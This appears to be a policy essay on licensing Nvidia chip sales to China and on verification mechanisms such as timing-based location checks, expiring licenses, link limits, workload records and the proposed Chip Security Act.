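Supporters of licensing can point to the ban's failures. Chinese dealers sell smuggled chips openly, and the army's known orders are small enough for them to fill. On this view, refusing to sell to Tencent does little to deprive a weapons laboratory, while Washington learns from a licensed sale who is buying, how many chips they want and how they will screen their customers. Nobody collects this information from buyers of smuggled chips. A legal supply might also lower prices and drive smugglers out of business, and every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company buys may replace one it would have ordered from Huawei.

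BIS made a version of this argument in January. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the sales as a way "to strengthen national security." In its rule, BIS adds that the conditions would make exports more transparent and keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

Opponents' strongest objection is that large sales would strengthen China's whole AI industry, which the army can draw on even if every buyer keeps its promise. They can make this objection while accepting that the army will get some chips anyway. Military units buy AI systems and services from civil companies, and imported chips can free domestic ones for military work. Conditions on who uses the imported chips do little to prevent either.

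The size of the sales therefore matters more to this objection than the identity of the buyers. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. That is roughly right for Nvidia, but it would not be for China if all the approved chips arrived. Since no licensed chip can score much more than 1.3 times as high as an H100, the 879,868 chips are worth about 1 million H100-equivalents. That is about 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce this year. But it is more than Huawei's expected output for the year, and it would increase China's stock, which was 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by about half.

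If the United States then had seven times as much computing power as China, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, a million extra chips for China would have reduced the ratio to about 4.6. The effect by the end of 2026 would be smaller, because American companies have also been adding chips quickly. China would still gain a lot from a program that officials described as limited.

The claim that sales keep China dependent on American technology looks weaker now that Beijing has restricted the H200 as well as the H20. Supporters can reply that Beijing has let some chips in and that Chinese companies clearly want more. Demand for computing power could eventually force Beijing to relent, particularly if Huawei cannot get enough memory. But then Chinese companies would buy American chips only until Huawei could replace them, and Washington would be helping them through the shortage that its own controls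 had created.

The argument about smuggling is harder to judge, because licensed sales did not bring prices down in 2026 but few licensed chips arrived. A larger supply might well have hurt the dealers, since a company that can buy from Nvidia with a warranty has little reason to pay twice as much for a smuggled server. Small military buyers would still need the dealers because they could not get a license. Legal sales could shrink the black market considerably without cutting off the customers Washington worries about most. They might even help those customers by reducing the competition for smuggled chips.

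Licensing does have one advantage over a ban, since it lets Washington threaten to cut off a buyer's future supplies. During the Cold War, control of spare parts gave this threat some force. A buyer of AI chips similarly has a reason to behave well if it expects a better chip next year.

But the threat works only while the buyer expects more deliveries. Nvidia has stopped shipping, Beijing may not let in the chips that are waiting, and many in Congress want to end the sales. The companies that received H200s in 2026 must still obey their license conditions, but they have less to lose by breaking them than when they signed.

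## Verifying chips by location checks and hardware limits

Chinese companies already have tens of thousands of H200s, and BIS has few ways of learning what happens to them. Supporters of on-chip verification want the chip to supply that evidence, or to stop working if its owner breaks the rules. They have proposed checks on a chip's location, which are close to ready, and three measures that are further from ready: licenses that expire unless renewed, limits on how many chips can work together, and records of the jobs a chip has run.

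### Timing a chip's reply

A trusted server checks a chip's location by sending it a random number and timing the reply. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, so the server can tell which chip replied. The number is new each time, so the owner cannot prepare an answer in advance.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A chip that replies after t milliseconds is therefore at most

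300 × t / 2

kilometers away. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 750 km from the server. It is probably closer, because signals in fiber-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables seldom run straight, but only the larger figure is certain.

Suppose a company in Singapore buys chips and secretly sends them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to get from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. If the chips used to reply to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, their replies will now be late, and no equipment in Shenzhen can reduce the delay below 17 milliseconds.

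A slow reply, by contrast, proves very little, because a busy network or a roundabout cable route can delay the reply from a nearby chip. If the answer takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the server, whether in Shenzhen or in the next building. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. More servers would help honest owners, because a chip needs to reply quickly to only one of them.

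Location checks are harder near borders. A server 150 km from China can show that a chip is outside China only if the chip's reply arrives within 1 millisecond, and an ordinary internet connection may be too slow for that.

In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed timing checks for AI chips. Its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged that manufacturers could add them fairly cheaply in software, and that the checks would be less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. It suggested combining them with a central chip registry, which regulators would need in order to know where each chip is supposed to be.

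### What silence shows

An owner can also take a chip offline. Burga argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that this would alert BIS, because the chip would stop confirming that it was in a permitted place. But chips also stop reporting for legitimate reasons, such as when they break, sit in warehouses or run in secure buildings with no internet connection.

Suppose a million chips are abroad and smugglers have taken 1,000 of them, all now silent. If 2 percent of the other chips are also silent, BIS has about 21,000 silent chips, of which only one in 21 is smuggled. Silence is therefore weak grounds for an accusation, but it is a good way to choose which chips to inspect. An inspector who follows up silent chips will find a smuggled one almost 50 times as often as an inspector who picks chips at random. This matters because BIS has few resources, as Transformer's *Chip location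 verification is the new export control battleground* describes.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. It compares the timing method with video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips, and favors timing checks backed by physical inspections. It says these checks should produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings.

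Location checks suit the kind of smuggling that a country-wide ban encourages. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. A chip in Moscow would need at least about 33 milliseconds to respond to a server in Mumbai. In the Megaspeed case, regular checks could have shown which of the 50,000 missing processors were still responding from Southeast Asia. The rest might have been in storage, but BIS could have asked about those specific processors long before anyone counted them by hand.

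### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the free, open-source tool lets customers see their chips on a map, monitor their condition and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays.

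*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that in February 2026 the tool could identify the country a chip was in but seemed to work only on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. So the tool could apparently track the chips that Washington refused to license for China, but not the older H200s it was licensing.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, outside the United States, but did not say when the requirement would begin. Customers will be able to use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue to visit sites after delivery. The announcement came soon after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive and shortly before he was due to answer questions in Congress.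 *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data center processors, which is less than 2 percent of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects the company to make this year. The count also doesn't show how often the software reports the wrong country for a chip, or how easily an owner could fool it.

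The available accuracy figures are for the method in general. Tang and Tran's working group put the accuracy of early prototypes at a few hundred miles, while CSET gives about 20 miles as the best achievable, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Accuracy of a few hundred miles is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but even 20 miles would not reliably distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, because the two cities share a border.

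Honest companies have a good reason to adopt the tool. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told CRN that his company would adopt it if this helped its customers get approval for chips. Once most honest companies have adopted it, those that refuse will stand out.

Nvidia earns money from the customers it is checking, and the Bucy report raised the same objection to supervised computers. CSET recommends that an independent organization certified by BIS run the location-check servers instead. It also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales.

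### Expiring licenses, link limits and workload records

The other mechanisms would do more than locate a chip, but Burga thinks some may need years of research before manufacturers can build them securely.

With an expiring license, a chip runs at full speed only if its owner regularly loads a new code from the manufacturer or a regulator. Washington could then punish a buyer by withholding codes for chips the buyer already had, much as it could once withhold spare parts for a supervised computer. Investigators would still have to discover the breach. If codes last 90 days and they discover military work halfway through, the work can continue for another 45 days. Weekly codes would cut this to a few days, but then a short dispute or a fault at the issuer could shut down an honest buyer's data center.

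A link limit restricts how quickly a chip can exchange data with chips outside a fixed group. It is meant to prevent companies from training large AI models, which requires thousands of chips to share results constantly. Suppose each chip must exchange 200 gigabytes after every 10 seconds of calculation. At 400 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes half a second. At 1 gigabyte a second, it takes 200 seconds, and training takes 20 times as long. Engineers can reduce the delay by exchanging data less often, so the real effect would be smaller.

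A link limit restricts the size of a job, whatever its purpose. It would hinder a civil company training a large model more than a weapons laboratory running a simulation on a few dozen chips. The army could also run a finished civil model on a single server. A link limit is therefore better suited to slowing China's AI industry than to enforcing a promise of civil use.

Workload records come closest to showing what a chip is used for. Cloud companies already measure how much computing each customer uses for billing. Burga proposes building a secure version of this metering into the chip, which would reveal violations without exposing sensitive data. But a large job can look like several small ones. Members of Tang and Tran's working group thought that if users could split a job among about ten clusters of chips, regulators would have to set their thresholds ten times lower. They would then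 have to examine many more ordinary customers and compare activity across accounts to see which jobs belonged together.

| Mechanism | What it can establish | Readiness | Effect on military work in an approved data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip is near a trusted server | In use on some chips | None |
| Expiring license | The issuer still permits use | Secure version needs research | Stops it, once somebody has found it |
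| Link limit | Large groups of chips cannot share data quickly | Secure version needs research | Slows large jobs but allows small ones |
| Workload record | How much computing took place, perhaps for whom | Billing records exist; a secure chip version needs research | Could reveal it, if the record is detailed and honest |

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes, to reduce the government's ignorance of where chips go after export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions:

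- Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. It must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion to "destinations of concern", as far as is practicable.
- Also within a year, the department must make companies tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there are signs of tampering. Companies get reasonable time to repair a fault first.
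- The department must study stronger mechanisms within two years. It may then require them within another two, so they could be four years away.

The act does not require timing checks, so the department could instead accept, for example, periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a buyer might have time to prepare. The 2025 bill gave the department only 180 days to impose the first requirement.

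The reporting rule may be the act's most useful provision. At present, BIS needs some reason to suspect a buyer. Under the act, a failure to confirm a chip's location would itself be reportable, so the exporter would have to explain it before anyone had proved that the chip was in China.

By early December, congressional leaders were attaching the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The final text had not appeared by December 4, so the deadlines may still change. Faisal describes the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests the department could still choose between them. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales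 of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, recalled in an interview with MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted during technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview.

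Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of an unrecorded conversation deserves some caution. But two weeks after the summary appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require its own location tool abroad, which makes his account more believable and weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. The association's objection that the technology is untested is stronger, because locating the chips of cooperative customers is much easier than catching a customer who has the chip and months to work out how to defeat the check. There is good reason to test the checks before relying on them, but since the law would let the department choose inspections instead, this uncertainty is a weak reason to reject it.

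Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would prevent an advanced chip from connecting until its operating license had been verified. This would in effect be an expiring license, and it would be much harder to get either the industry or Beijing to accept it.

### Chips that stay where they belong

The act's main test is whether a chip has reached a country of concern illegally. An H200 licensed to Tencent is in China legally, so it would pass for as long as it stayed there. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants exported chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to", but the US government already knows the country for licensed chips.

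Location checks are too imprecise to confirm that a chip is still at the approved site. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 3,200 square kilometers, an area larger than Shenzhen. A chip could move from Tencent's data center to a military laboratory across the city without leaving the circle.

Even that precision would require trusted servers nearby, which the Chinese government would have to allow. Servers abroad would locate chips far less precisely. A chip in Beijing would need at least 6.3 milliseconds to respond to a server in Seoul, about 950 km away, but a chip in Shanghai, which is slightly closer to Seoul, could respond in the same time. Inspector visits therefore remain the better check against diversion of licensed chips inside China.

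Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore cannot reveal whom a chip is serving.

To detect this, a use check would have to link every job to the real customer, even when another company rents the computing power on that customer's behalf. It would also need details of the program and the data. A simulation of air flowing around an airliner uses much of the same mathematics as one for a missile, and software that finds damaged crops in satellite pictures can be retrained to find vehicles. Someone would have to tell these uses apart, which the inspectors of the 1990s could not do. The record of each job would also have to come from hardware that the owner could not alter, despite having the chip for years.

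The supervised computer at Serpukhov met some of these requirements because it had few users and resident engineers could watch them. A large cloud company has thousands of customers, including banks and hospitals. A record detailed enough to expose a military job would also expose these customers' private data and trade secrets.

### Whether either side would agree

Beijing has already objected to tracking features when they were only proposed. At the end of July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for exported chips to carry tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any "backdoor" through which outsiders could control them.

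Two weeks later Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments of AI chips they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices were separate from the chips, so they don't show that the H20 had a tracker, but they do show that the US government was willing to track chips without telling the buyer.

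China's concern has some basis, but how much depends on the mechanism. A timing check reveals roughly where a chip is and little else. Chinese engineers could read Nvidia's open-source software, though they would still have to trust the chip underneath it. An expiring license is much more threatening, since Washington could use it to shut down Chinese data centers in a crisis. Workload records would let a rival government see what Chinese companies and researchers were doing.

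American officials doubt that Tencent could refuse an order from the Chinese government, and Chinese officials have similar doubts about Nvidia and the American government. Chinese law also makes cooperation harder. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to get official permission before giving foreign law enforcement agencies any data stored in China, so a cloud company could not promise BIS its records on its own authority.

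The objection also suits Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that officials have approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Tang and Tran expect closer monitoring to strengthen the case for self-sufficiency. Tracking features would give Beijing another reason to restrict imported chips, though it would probably restrict them even without such features.

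Washington may be no more willing to rely on these mechanisms. Burga proposed tightening the limits on unlicensed sales of ordinary AI chips to less trusted countries and keeping the existing limits for more secure chips. But Burga would not use security features to justify sales to China or Russia, because a determined government might defeat any of them. If one engineer in a military laboratory bypassed a workload record, the same method might work on every chip of that model. False records would then be worse than none, because officials would believe them while the military work continued.

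A narrower check might be easier to accept. Some members of Tang and Tran's working group saw a possible future for techniques that verify one fact without revealing anything else. Such a technique might show, for example, that a chip had not taken part in any job using more than 1,000 chips, without identifying the customer or the program. Both governments would have to inspect the design and agree on who made the chips and ran the servers. This check could support an agreement to limit the training of very large models, but it would not detect a military simulation on 75 chips, the kind of work a promise of civil use is supposed to exclude.
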